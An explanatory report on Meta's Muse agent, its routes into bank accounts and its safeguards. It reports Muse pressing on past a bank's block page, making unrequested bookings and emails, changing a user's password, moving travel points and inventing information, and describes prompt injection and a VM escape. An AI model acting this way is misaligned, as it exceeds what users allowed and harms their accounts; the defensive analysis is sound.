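# Meta's Muse agent and the October 2026 bank restrictions on AI agents

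## Muse, and the ways software gets into a bank account

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can operate a web browser, log in to websites and pay for things, so people can ask it to handle their money. In October 2026, several large banks in the United States and Canada restricted third-party agents, which customers get from a company other than the bank, and some of these banks mentioned Muse by name. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, for the technology publication The Information, that some of the biggest US banks, including JPMorgan, restrict agents' access to personal accounts while smaller banks are opening theirs.

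How much such a restriction matters depends on whether and how the agent reaches the account. Outside software usually logs in with the customer's password, receives data through a go-between company, or pays with a card without touching the account.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, uses email as an example. A chatbot can help someone draft a reply to a coworker, while an agent can in theory read the coworker's message, work out what the user would want to answer and send the reply without step-by-step instructions.

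The agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of what is on the screen, and produces the next action, such as a click or a line of typing. An ordinary program carries out that action and sends the model a description of the new screen. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent has to ask the user something.

An agent's mistakes have direct effects, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Summer Yue, a Meta employee, wrote publicly that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared before Muse, had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

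Muse runs on Meta's servers, not on the user's phone or laptop. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests thinking of it as a computer on those servers that can control the accounts a person connects to it. According to Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, each user gets a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, the Muse Secure VM, which has its own browser and holds the user's data and logins. (A virtual computer is a walled-off share of a larger machine that behaves like a separate machine.) Muse keeps working there after the user closes the app. At launch, it used a language model called Muse Spark.

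The browser's location matters to a bank. Muse opens the bank's website in a browser that runs in Meta's cloud, possibly while the customer is asleep.

### The launch and the first ten million users

At launch, Meta offered Muse only in the United States and only to people aged 18 and over. They could use it on iOS, on Android and on the web at muse.ai, or message it in WhatsApp. Meta said most of what people need would be free, and Axios reported that the two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. Sources, a technology newsletter, puts the free allowance at up to 100 million tokens a week. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process. 100 million tokens are very roughly 75 million English words, though an agent uses them quickly because it has to process every page it opens.

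Canadians had to wait ten days for Muse. *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (Quintet, 2026) noted on 8 September that Canada's App Store did not list the app. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reported on 18 September that Meta had announced the Canadian release on X that day. Canadian banks' customers could therefore have used Muse for at most a few weeks before the October restrictions.

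The early user numbers are hard to compare because each one measures something different. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, gives The Information's figure of more than 500,000 people using Muse in its first week. At a Meta developer event in late September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "millions" had tried it. On 21 October, he told financial analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and most coverage repeats this figure. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported it as ten million accounts in a month and a half. The Associated Press also carried the number in Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, but that story wrongly dates the launch to August.

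Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports from the same call that a quarter of those who adopted Muse used it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. In the first week, people bought so much through Muse that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, to raise credit limits, though Zuckerberg did not say by how much.

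Zuckerberg said on the call that Muse was at "more than twice the level that Threads started at", Threads being Meta's rival to X. A Chinese summary of the call, 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, ties the comparison to retention, the share of early users who keep coming back. The comparison makes sense on that reading, but it would be plainly wrong for sign-ups, since Threads reached 100 million users in five days. According to the same summary, Plaid, a company that supplies bank data to apps, said it had never had such an active connector, which is Meta's term for a built-in link between Muse and another service. This is a partner's compliment reported secondhand, so it deserves little weight, but it is the only hint in these figures about bank accounts. Meta's ten million counts people with an agent, and the number who had linked a bank account to it could be far smaller.

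Even so, the scale was new. Muse was free, Meta advertised it as needing no technical experience, and millions of people had it on their phones. Banks could hardly treat them as a handful of enthusiasts, as they could with customers who ran OpenClaw.

Meta also has a financial reason to want Muse to buy things. Muse had no advertising at launch, and Zuckerberg said in October that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale.

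### Logging in with the customer's password

The most direct way into an account is credential sharing, or giving another party the username and password. The agent opens the bank's website in its browser and logs in. If the bank sends a one-time code to the customer's phone, the customer gives it to the agent. The agent then uses the site much as a person would.

It can read everything the customer can read there, including balances, old statements and the names of people the customer has paid. It can also do nearly everything the customer can do, which on most banking sites includes paying bills, sending transfers and adding new recipients.

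Read-only access lets software see balances and transactions but not move money. Write access lets it start payments, transfers or trades. Suppose a $140 electricity bill is due on Friday and the checking account holds $90. An agent with read-only access can warn its user about the shortfall, while one with write access can move $50 from savings and pay the bill.

An ordinary bank password gives both read and write access, and the customer cannot share only one of them. Axios reports that Muse users can set read and write access separately for the services they connect, and can limit a permission to a particular task, transaction or period of time. But these limits exist only in Meta's software. If a user tells Muse only to read the account and Muse makes a transfer anyway, the bank has no record of the instruction and no reason to treat the transfer differently from any other.

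The bank sees a correct username and password followed by a series of page requests. The login form has no field that identifies the user as a program. There may be indirect signs, such as a connection from a cloud data center where the bank would expect a home network, but these are ambiguous because a thief with a stolen password also logs in from an unfamiliar machine. To the bank, an agent that the customer gave access to can look much like a criminal.

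Meta responds to concerns about passwords by saying that Muse can use them from secure storage without seeing them. If that works as described, Muse is less likely to leak a password. This arrangement doesn't solve the bank's problem, because Muse can still log in and access the whole account.

Before the banks imposed their restrictions, the restaurant booking service Resy had already made clear that it would delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on the October call that she expected the market to "evolve away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

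### A feed through a data aggregator

A data aggregator is a company that passes account data from banks to apps with the customer's consent. Plaid is the best-known American one, and Muse had a Plaid connection from its first day. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 financial institutions and financial apps in the United States, according to *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, which McGuirk (2026) wrote for Plaid.

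According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the user picks a bank from a list inside the app, logs in with their bank credentials, chooses which accounts to share and agrees to share them. The app then receives a token, a long string of characters that stands for the user's permission. It presents this token whenever it requests new data, so it never needs the password.

The software can read only what the permission covers. McGuirk says the data people can share with Muse includes balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. Users can manage the connection later in Plaid Portal, whereas the only sure way to take back a shared password is to change it.

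The software usually has read-only access, which lets it view account information but not change anything. ChatGPT has had a similar connection. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* relays OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot see full account numbers or make any changes to the accounts.

Whether an aggregator's connection can move money or only read account data depends on which product the app has bought. Plaid, for example, also sells a product called Transfer, which Contrary Research says moves money between banks over ACH, the standard US network for bank transfers, and over two instant payment networks, RTP and FedNow. For Muse, McGuirk names Transactions, Investments, Liabilities and Balance, all of which supply information, and does not mention Transfer. The announcement promises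 that people can "take action" through Muse, but the products it names would let Muse advise someone to pay down a debt, not make the payment.

The bank can observe much more here than with a shared password, at least when the aggregator uses an API, a channel through which two companies' programs exchange data directly without a web page. The bank then knows that the request comes from Plaid and which customer and accounts it concerns, and it can cut off the connection without locking the customer out. In an older method, the aggregator kept the customer's password and logged in to the bank's site itself. An undated U.S. Bank announcement, *Plaid and US Bank collaborate to deliver a secure open finance experience*, shows how common this method still was, since it refers to Plaid's goal of moving 75% of its traffic to APIs by the end of 2021. Credential sharing was therefore a problem for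 banks long before customers used AI agents.

### A card that never opens the account

An agent that only needs to buy something can pay with a card, without entering the customer's bank account. Stripe provides this for Muse through its digital wallet, Link, which either uses a payment method the customer has saved or issues a card number that works for a single approved purchase.

This gives the software no information about the account, including its balance and transactions, and Stripe says that Muse cannot see the underlying payment details either. The software can spend the customer's money within whatever the customer has approved, but strictly speaking this is neither read-only nor write access to the account. An agent with only a card could buy a $200 coat with no way to check whether the rent is due tomorrow.

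The bank that issued the customer's card receives a request to approve a charge, as it does when the customer shops in person, and it can approve or decline. It has no login to inspect. If the customer's savings are at a different bank, that bank may not see the purchase at all. Blocking agents from a bank's website therefore does not by itself stop Muse from spending customers' money in shops.

At launch, Muse could use the Plaid feed to see that an account was low and the Link card to buy groceries. Together, the two cover much of what people would want from a financial assistant. With the bank password, an agent could also move money from savings to checking, pay someone through the bank's own payment page, or change the account details. An agent, or someone who had tricked it, could do the most damage with these actions.

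### September to December 2026

- September: Meta releases Muse in the United States on the 8th and in Canada on the 18th.
- October: Large US and Canadian banks restrict third-party agents.
- November: Plaid begins supplying read-only account data to Instinct, a rival agent, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026).
- December: Muse reaches the European Union, as Vegvari (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, reports.

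## What Muse could do with a user's money

At launch, Muse could buy things with a card and read a user's account data through Plaid. In its launch statement, Meta neither offered bank transfers nor ruled them out. But Muse also had a general-purpose browser, which could open bank websites as well as shopping sites.

Meta and its partners have described Muse's shopping functions in some detail. There is much less evidence about transfers, and the most direct is a newspaper's test from December.

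### Paying with Link

Link checkout worked from the US launch on 8 September. The user has to connect Muse to a Link account with a saved payment method. Muse doesn't need a bank login.

Muse pays with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, according to Stripe, and with a single-use card number elsewhere. In both cases, the user sees the total in the chat and approves it before Muse pays.

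Suppose Muse finds a pair of running shoes for $95, plus $8 for shipping. The user approves $103, Link issues a card number for the purchase, and Muse enters it in the shop's payment form. If the shop tried to charge $140, the payment should fail, since Stripe limits the card to the approved purchase. Anyone who later stole the number from the shop couldn't buy anything with it.

Stripe built this wallet for agents in general before Meta adopted it. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, an agent can get either a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token, a code that a seller can charge in place of a card number. The money comes from the cards and bank accounts in the user's wallet, so a card payment by Muse can take money out of a checking account.

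Stripe announced the Muse connection for US consumers. It is unclear whether Canadians could pay the same way when Muse became available in Canada ten days later.

The customer's bank can also block a purchase. Koh and Chee (2026) report in *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, an article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, that JPMorgan Chase blocked agents from using customers' credit cards for purchases and from entering their accounts. JPMorgan was the largest US credit card issuer in 2025. If a user's only saved card came from Chase, Muse might be able to fill a basket but not pay for it.

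### What Link's purchase protections cover

Meta said Muse was the first AI agent to come with Link's purchase protections. These include free cover for damaged or lost items, refunds when a price drops, free returns and a return guarantee. Link also lists cover for theft. The protections apply only to "eligible purchases".

PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* reports the claim limits listed on a Link help page: £500 a claim for damage, loss or theft, £250 for returns, £500 for price drops and £1,000 for a refund guarantee. An insurance company, Cover Genius, assesses the claims. American buyers may well have different limits, because these are in pounds and the page had a banner marking the feature as unavailable in the reader's region.

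These protections help with a blender that arrives broken, but they have no obvious use for an electricity bill. None of the listed categories covers money sent to the wrong person. Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, using Link does not change the customer's relationship with their bank or card company.

### Shop Pay, shop websites and 1Password

At launch, Meta described Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service, as "coming soon". Shop Pay stores a shopper's card and address for use in many online shops. A user would need a Shop Pay account but not a bank login.

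Meta had apparently built some of this already. About three hours after the announcement, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas published the results of his inspection of Muse's code. According to PPC Land, he found one checkout mode for Link, one for Shopify, and one in which Muse types card details into a shop's own form. He thought the Shopify mode was "most likely" Shop Pay. Each mode asks the user to allow or deny the payment, and a user who declines them all can finish the purchase on the shop's website. The code is good evidence that Meta had built these modes, but weaker evidence that users could turn them on.

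The form-filling mode matters most for banks, because paying a bill on a bank's website also means filling in forms. It works on almost any site, but Kaziukėnas found it slow and fragile, and he expected most website operators to block agents that browse this way. Amazon soon blocked Muse over security and privacy concerns, according to a GeekWire report of 20 September relayed in PYMNTS's *Amazon Bars Meta’s Muse AI Agent From eCommerce Marketplace* (2026).

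The Shopify route avoids that conflict because the merchant agrees to it in advance. Manil Uppal, who works on software for shopping agents, wrote that both Shopify and the merchant have to approve an agent's access. This favors big companies such as Meta, which can negotiate for approval. The approval process also lets the merchant know when a customer has sent an agent, which it can't tell from a form filled in by a browser.

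Meta also said that support for 1Password, a program that stores passwords, was "coming soon" and would let Muse use people's existing logins. Many people keep their bank password in a program like this. Signing Muse in to a bank could then take little more than permission to use a saved login, whereas without this support the user has to type the password into Muse's browser. This is an inference, since Meta did not mention banks in connection with 1Password.

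### QuickBooks and Stripe for small businesses

On 29 September, Meta launched Muse for Small Business with connectors for Shopify, Slack, Stripe and QuickBooks, Intuit's bookkeeping software (Cross, 2026, *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe*). The owner connects an existing account with each service and gives Muse permission to use it. A week later, Adams (2026) described the QuickBooks arrangement in *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking* as a way for entrepreneurs to reach financial services and payments quickly.

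The Stripe connector is easy to confuse with Link because Stripe runs both. Link stores a consumer's payment methods. A Stripe business account collects money from a shop's customers, and its owner can issue refunds or have the balance paid into a bank account. An agent with read-only access to a baker's Stripe account might report which invoices are overdue, while one with write access might be able to issue a refund, which moves money without anyone accessing the baker's bank account.

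Cross says the connectors are meant to automate commerce and finance work. That could include refunds, but this description doesn't establish that Muse can issue them.

The limit on advertising is firmer. Cross reports that new campaigns created through Muse stay paused until a person turns them on in Ads Manager, Meta's tool for advertisers. A similar rule for banking would let Muse fill in a transfer but require the customer to submit it. Meta's launch statement includes no such rule.

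### Tracking expenses

The Finances feature, also available from 8 September, uses the read-only Plaid connection, which the customer sets up with a bank login. McGuirk says this data could inform decisions such as adjusting a budget or cancelling a subscription.

Muse may not need the feed to track spending. Before launch, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026) suggested that Muse might use the bank and card statements in a user's email. This was a guess about an unreleased product, but a reasonable one, because Muse can read email with the user's permission, and a bank that blocked agents from its website would not prevent that.

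In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, a *New York Times* article, Tan (2026) describes using Muse nonstop for two weeks. He connected his bank accounts and email, and had Muse do dozens of tasks, including ordering his groceries. He found it the most useful AI app he had ever used. Connecting an account and buying groceries are separate functions, so having done both doesn't mean that Muse moved money out of the connected account.

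Meta's chief AI officer had said that Muse could save a person $1,000, but a second tester had less success than the first, saving $35 in TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000*. One tester's result is weak evidence of what the average user would save. Muse also doesn't need write access to a bank account to save money this way. If it spots a forgotten $15 streaming subscription, it can try to cancel the subscription on the streaming company's website.

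### Would Muse make a bank transfer?

Muse has the tools to work with a user's bank account. *Meta Muse*, a setup guide from the AI phone call company Bland, lists three ways for Muse to connect to a service: a built-in connector, API credentials that the user provides, and the browser. According to the technology site tbreak, Muse can use the browser when a service has no public API, with the user supplying the login. For most customers, a bank's website is such a service.

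Koh and Chee's newspaper tested this for an article published on 6 December. A user told Muse to access an account at OCBC, a Singapore bank that had blocked third-party agents. Muse first reached a page that denied it access. It kept trying without further instruction, eventually reached the login page, and asked the user to enter her credentials. Koh and Chee don't report a login or a transfer after that.

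The test shows that Muse would try to enter a bank account when asked, and would keep trying after the bank had turned it away, but not that it would pay anyone. If Meta had barred Muse from banking sites everywhere after October, Muse should have refused the request, but only OCBC's website did. The test covered one bank in Singapore, where Muse became available in October, and Meta could have set different rules in North America or for later steps such as transfers.

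According to Koh and Chee, Meta says Muse will always ask before making a purchase or sending an email. A bank transfer is strictly neither, but Meta's launch statement gives these only as examples of "sensitive actions", and it would be odd for Muse to ask before a small purchase but not before a large transfer. However, Axios reported that Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised, and it's unclear whether paying a regular monthly bill would count as one.

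The policy may also fail in practice. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026), employees told Meta that Muse had taken actions they didn't request, including a booking, and had given them made-up information. A booking is very different from a bank transfer, but these reports came from Meta's own staff and describe the kind of failure that would matter most if Muse had access to a bank account.

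Banks' descriptions of agents don't show whether Muse made transfers either. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports in *Scoop* that agents were operating inside US customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission and login. She does not name Muse. She reports that bank executives feared agents might move funds, but gives no example of a completed transfer.

The evidence that Muse could place trades is even less direct. The read-only Plaid connection cannot place them. The browser could in principle operate a stockbroker's website as it would a bank's. The API credentials that Bland mentions are another possibility, because some brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges give customers keys that let a program place orders. A user could give Muse such a key, but it is unconfirmed whether Muse would use it to trade.

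Muse could also contact a bank by phone, even if the bank's website blocked it. It called Tan's dental insurer for him, gave his member ID, answered a security question, waited on hold and then connected him to a representative. Banks also use security questions on the phone, and Mills reports that some banks had tracked agents contacting their call centers. This doesn't show that Muse could persuade a bank to make a transfer.

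Muse could probably complete a simple bill payment if the bank gave it access and the customer approved. The task requires reading a page and filling in a form, which Muse does elsewhere. This is an inference from its other abilities, and Meta did not advertise bill payment.

### A $180 electricity bill, paid with a one-time card

Take someone with an electricity bill of $180, due on Friday, who asks Muse to pay it with Link.

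Muse first opens the electricity company's website. It may need the customer's password for that site, or the company may have a guest page that requires only a customer number. If there is a password, Muse's virtual computer keeps it in secure storage, and it gives access to an account with bills and meter readings. Muse does not use the bank password, and the bank sees nothing at this stage.

Muse finds the amount due and shows it to the user. Some utilities add a fee for card payments, but suppose this one doesn't. The user approves $180 in the chat. Link then issues a card number for that payment, and Muse types it into the electricity company's form.

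Link takes the money from the user's saved payment method. If this is a credit card, the bank that issued it sees a charge and decides whether to approve it. If it is a checking account, the bank sees a withdrawal. The bank does not see a login in either case.

If Muse misreads a $180 bill as $1,800, the user can catch the error in the approval message. If the message shows $180 but Muse tries to pay $1,800, the card should not cover it. The user could still approve the wrong total, but the mistake would be limited to one payment to one company.

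### The same bill, paid through the bank's website

This time the user asks Muse to pay from a checking account, using the bank's own bill-payment page.

Muse opens the bank's website in its cloud browser, though the bank may refuse the connection. If the login page loads, Muse prompts the user to enter their username and password. Muse's secure storage then holds a working bank password, even if the language model never receives it. Because the login comes from a computer the bank doesn't recognise, the bank may text a one-time code to the user, who passes it on to Muse.

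Next, Muse opens the bill-payment page. If the customer has never paid this bill through the bank, Muse has to add the electricity company as a new recipient, with its name and the customer's account number. It enters $180 and schedules the payment for Friday. To the bank, this looks like an unfamiliar computer logging in, adding a recipient and immediately sending it money.

If Muse asks for approval, the user approves the payment in Muse's chat, but the bank receives no record of this. The bank authorises the payment based on the password, the code and the click on its "confirm" button, all of which come through Muse's browser.

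If Muse misreads the bill as $1,800 in this version, the user might again catch the mistake in the approval message. But if the user approves $180 and Muse enters $1,800 on the bank's form, the bank receives a valid instruction to pay $1,800 and may well carry it out if the account has enough money. Link's card limit does not apply, although the bank may have its own limits.

The bank password also keeps working after the bill is paid, unlike the one-time card number. The password gives access to the savings account, the list of recipients and the page for changing the customer's phone number.

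| Function | Read-only access | Card payment | Account transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link checkout | No | Yes, from 8 September | No, though a bank account can fund the purchase |
| Shop Pay | No | Announced as "coming soon" | No |
| Finances, through Plaid | Yes, from 8 September | No | No |
| QuickBooks and Stripe connectors | Business records, from 29 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bank's website in Muse's browser | No, a password normally gives full access | Not needed | Inferred; the December test reached a login page |

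## How Muse guards passwords and asks permission

Meta designed Muse assuming that it would make mistakes and that people would sometimes attack it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), written by a vice president in Meta's AI unit and published on launch day, explains the design. Muse works in a closed-off part of its virtual computer and has no access to the user's real passwords. Everything it sends out has to pass Sentinel, a second agent on the same machine, which asks the user for permission when it finds none for an action.

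These controls may well prevent many bad transfers. But they all operate on Meta's side, where a bank can't see them.

### One email, from request to record

Suppose a user asks Muse to email last month's bank statement to her accountant. Her request goes from the app straight to her virtual machine, the Muse Secure VM. Sheasha describes two separate zones in this machine. Muse, its tools and her working files are in the "runtime cell", a container with its own file system and restricted powers. Sentinel and the stored passwords are outside it. Even if Muse had full administrator rights inside the cell, it would have none over the rest of the machine. Meta separated the zones because the cell has to process material from strangers, such as incoming email and web pages.

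Muse makes a plan to find the statement in her inbox, write a short note and send both to the accountant. Separate models check the main language model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch signs of an attack.

Muse can write the email inside the cell but can't send it from there. According to Meta's launch statement, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the action and, if there isn't one, asks the user. If she has let Muse read her email but not send any, Sentinel holds the message and shows her an approval prompt.

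The prompt reaches her without passing through the language model, according to David Singleton, a Meta vice president of engineering. If the model wrote the prompt, someone who tricked the model could make a dangerous request look harmless.

If she approves, Sentinel lets the email out and the action appears in her audit trail, a record of what Muse has done and plans to do. In *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, Columbus (2026) found no similar record for a company's security staff in Meta's launch documents or in the product.

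Meta's promise that Muse will ask before every email holds only if the email policy is set to "always ask". If users can change that policy to "always allow", they can turn off the check.

Two secondhand sources suggest that Sentinel should ask permission before a bank transfer. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, lists transferring funds among the actions that Sentinel halts. Vellum, which sells a rival agent, says financial transactions and high-risk web forms bring up a confirmation message. Neither source describes trying a transfer.

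### A password Muse can use but not read

When a user gives Muse a password, it goes into a credential store, which Columbus places inside her virtual machine but outside the runtime cell. Muse gets a stand-in, which it submits when it logs in somewhere. Sentinel replaces the stand-in with the real password as the request leaves the machine, so the language model never has the password. Meta says this also covers passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves.

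The protection is useful because a language model can repeat anything in its input. It might copy a password into a chat message or a file, or enter it on a fraudulent website. An attacker who tricked Muse into revealing everything it had about a bank login would get only the stand-in, which should be useless on any other computer. With the real password, the attacker could try to log in long after the user had stopped using Muse. The protection depends on Sentinel releasing each password only to the right website.

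Hiding the password doesn't limit what Muse can do after logging in. The bank's website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in, so Muse can usually continue without entering the password again. Someone who tricked Muse into adding a new payment recipient wouldn't need the password.

In Meta's internal tests, the agent sometimes misused access that people had given it. Churchill (2026), in *The agent was told to take the keys*, relays a report by The Information about Hatch, Meta's internal name for Muse. An employee connected a Gmail account to the unreleased agent and later found that it had changed the password on one of the employee's accounts. In other tests, it sent an email that nobody had asked for, and moved Chase Travel points, which have monetary value, into a hospitality account instead of completing a booking.

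These secondhand accounts predate the release and don't establish which of the launch controls were already running. Sheasha replies in general terms in his post, conceding that letting the software run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". He expects the safety systems to make mistakes less frequent and less damaging.

### What Meta can see, and the planned Confidential VM

Muse can't read the stored passwords, but Meta could still get access to them. According to SiliconANGLE, Singleton said that company policy forbids looking inside users' virtual machines but that Meta could technically do it. Muse also has to log in to websites while its user is asleep, so the machine must be able to unlock her passwords without her. In principle, whoever controls the machine could unlock them too.

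Some information leaves the machine in normal use. Sheasha says Muse sends out limited data for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (measuring how the product is running). XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) compares Meta's description with outside observations of a user's machine and notes that the browser can also run outside that machine. The private computer Meta describes therefore doesn't contain everything that handles a user's data.

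In September, Meta promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds. The machine would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware designed to keep data secret even from the company that owns the computer. Meta says it would have no access to the user's data.

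Such systems are difficult to get right. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's audit of an earlier Meta system, which uses similar hardware to process private WhatsApp messages. The audit found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees, and the paper explains how the notable ones were fixed. These findings are a reason to wait for an independent audit of Muse's version before relying on Meta's promise, though they don't predict how many flaws it will have, because WhatsApp's system is a different product.

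Confidential VM would do little for a bank, because Muse could still do everything in a banking session that it can do now. A disputed transfer might even become harder to investigate, since Meta may not be able to read the records on the machine without the customer's key.

### Instructions hidden in what Muse reads

McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains that in prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and an agent that reads them follows them with its user's privileges. The user never sees the attack. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and can't reliably distinguish which to follow.

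In the earlier example, Muse has to search the user's inbox for her bank statement. A stranger could email her instructions for Muse to send the statement somewhere else. If Muse were logged in to her bank, the stranger might instruct it to make a payment.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the first version of the language model, like many competing models, as "susceptible" to prompt injection when it works as an agent. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes tests of a later version by the company's red team, employees who attack a product to find its weaknesses. Muse launched with a newer model than either. Sheasha says Meta trained it to be aware of prompt injection, but he doesn't consider training enough and expects attacks to reach the agent sometimes.

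The rest of the design is supposed to limit what a successful attack can do. According to Vellum, Sentinel marks a process as tainted once it has taken in untrusted material from the web or another outside source. The process then loses its permission to act on the internet by itself, and the user has to approve what it does. The rule is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the attack. Even if a web page fooled Muse, Muse would still have to ask before sending anything out.

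Meta also pays people to find failures, offering up to $130,000 through its bug bounty for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the reward suggests Meta considers such attacks difficult but possible. Before launch, Meta ran a private version of the program and fixed problems that security researchers had found in realistic attacks.

Meta published general advice on this risk in October 2025, before it launched Muse. Under its "Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. Muse has all three if it reads a stranger's email and then works in its user's bank account. A person would then need to supervise it, which Muse's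 users do through the approval prompt.

### Permissions broader than the task

A permission prompt can help only if Sentinel shows it. Sentinel can enforce a read-only setting for email fairly easily if the email service has separate commands for reading and sending.

Permissions are harder to enforce on a bank's website. Checking a balance and making a transfer both send requests to the same site, so to allow one and block the other, Sentinel has to work out what each click will do. The button that sends the money may be labeled only "Continue". Meta may have solved this for common banks. If it hasn't, permission to use a bank's site is too broad for a user who only wants Muse to check her balance.

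Muse can also write its own connectors for services that have an API, using a key the user supplies. The key may give Muse far more access than the task needs. Columbus points out that a company's security staff could miss this access if their tools track only OAuth grants, the permissions people give through a service's own consent page.

VentureBeat, the publication Columbus writes for, tested how Muse uses write access by connecting it to a spreadsheet in a personal Google account and asking it to add a row about a business deal. Muse added the row in nine seconds. Columbus doesn't say whether Muse requested approval first. At that speed, a user would have little time to notice and stop an unwanted change. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment before publication.

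Old permissions are also a risk. Someone might give Muse access in September to sort out one bill and forget about it by December. Meta says people can reduce the access or disconnect the service whenever they want, but this only helps if they remember to do it.

### Approving without reading

A user who has approved a dozen harmless requests may not read the next one closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The falling attention is more worrying than the high approval rate, since most of the requests may have been fine. It could easily affect people who use Muse for errands all day.

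Meta can't solve this by adding more prompts. Reading web pages is a large part of Muse's work, so prompts would be very frequent if Sentinel prompted users every time Muse had read one. Standing permissions for routine actions reduce the number of prompts, and users may read the remaining ones more carefully, but a harmful action that looks routine can go through without a prompt.

Even when every part of the system works as designed, a careful user can approve a fraudulent payment. Suppose a forged invoice lists a criminal's account number under the name of the user's landlord. Muse prepares the payment, and the prompt correctly shows $1,200, the landlord's name and the account number from the invoice. The user approves it because she expected that amount, and few people know their landlord's account number by heart.

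The audit trail might help her discover the mistake later, if she checks it. She would probably find out sooner from the landlord.

### Flaws found before and after launch

The controls also depend on ordinary software, which has had serious flaws. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several in the weeks before launch, some of them in the Linux software that runs the virtual machines. The article draws on internal posts, security documents and an unnamed Meta source. At least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their virtual machine and read sensitive internal Meta databases. An escape of this kind can also expose other users' machines.

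The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends on it. Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued after the launch. The unnamed source called the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The executives' post, which confirms the reported escapes and the urgency, is better evidence than one person's account of colleagues' opinions. Koebler adds that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual.

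A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". Meta offers its highest bounty, $300,000, for an escape from the virtual machine. A bank also has reason to rank an escape above prompt injection, because an escape could expose the stored logins of many customers at once, while tricking one person's agent puts one customer at risk.

The second flaw was in Muse's Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work at the US National Security Agency, disclosed the flaw four days later. Malware already running on a user's Mac could take over the credential that the app used to control Muse. Wardle demonstrated this by getting the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and starting a Bluetooth scan on it.

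Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. Singleton stressed that an attacker could not use the flaw remotely, because the malicious software had to be on the Mac already. Wardle answered that a criminal could trick someone into running the software. The flaw was a way around the protections in Meta's cloud, because an attacker with that credential could give Muse orders as if he were its user. Columbus notes that it didn't defeat the protections themselves. Wardle's demonstration did not involve a bank account, and it is unclear whether the attacker could also have answered Muse's approval prompts.

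### What reaches the bank

The bank has no record of what a customer approves in Muse's chat. If she asks Muse to send $600 to her sister, then reads and approves the permission prompt, the bank receives only a correct login and a valid instruction.

If a malicious web page tricks Muse into sending $600 to a stranger and Sentinel lets the payment through, the bank again receives a correct login and a valid instruction. It might find the new recipient suspicious, but people pay new recipients every day. Meta's controls can make this second case rarer, but they give the bank no way to tell the two cases apart.

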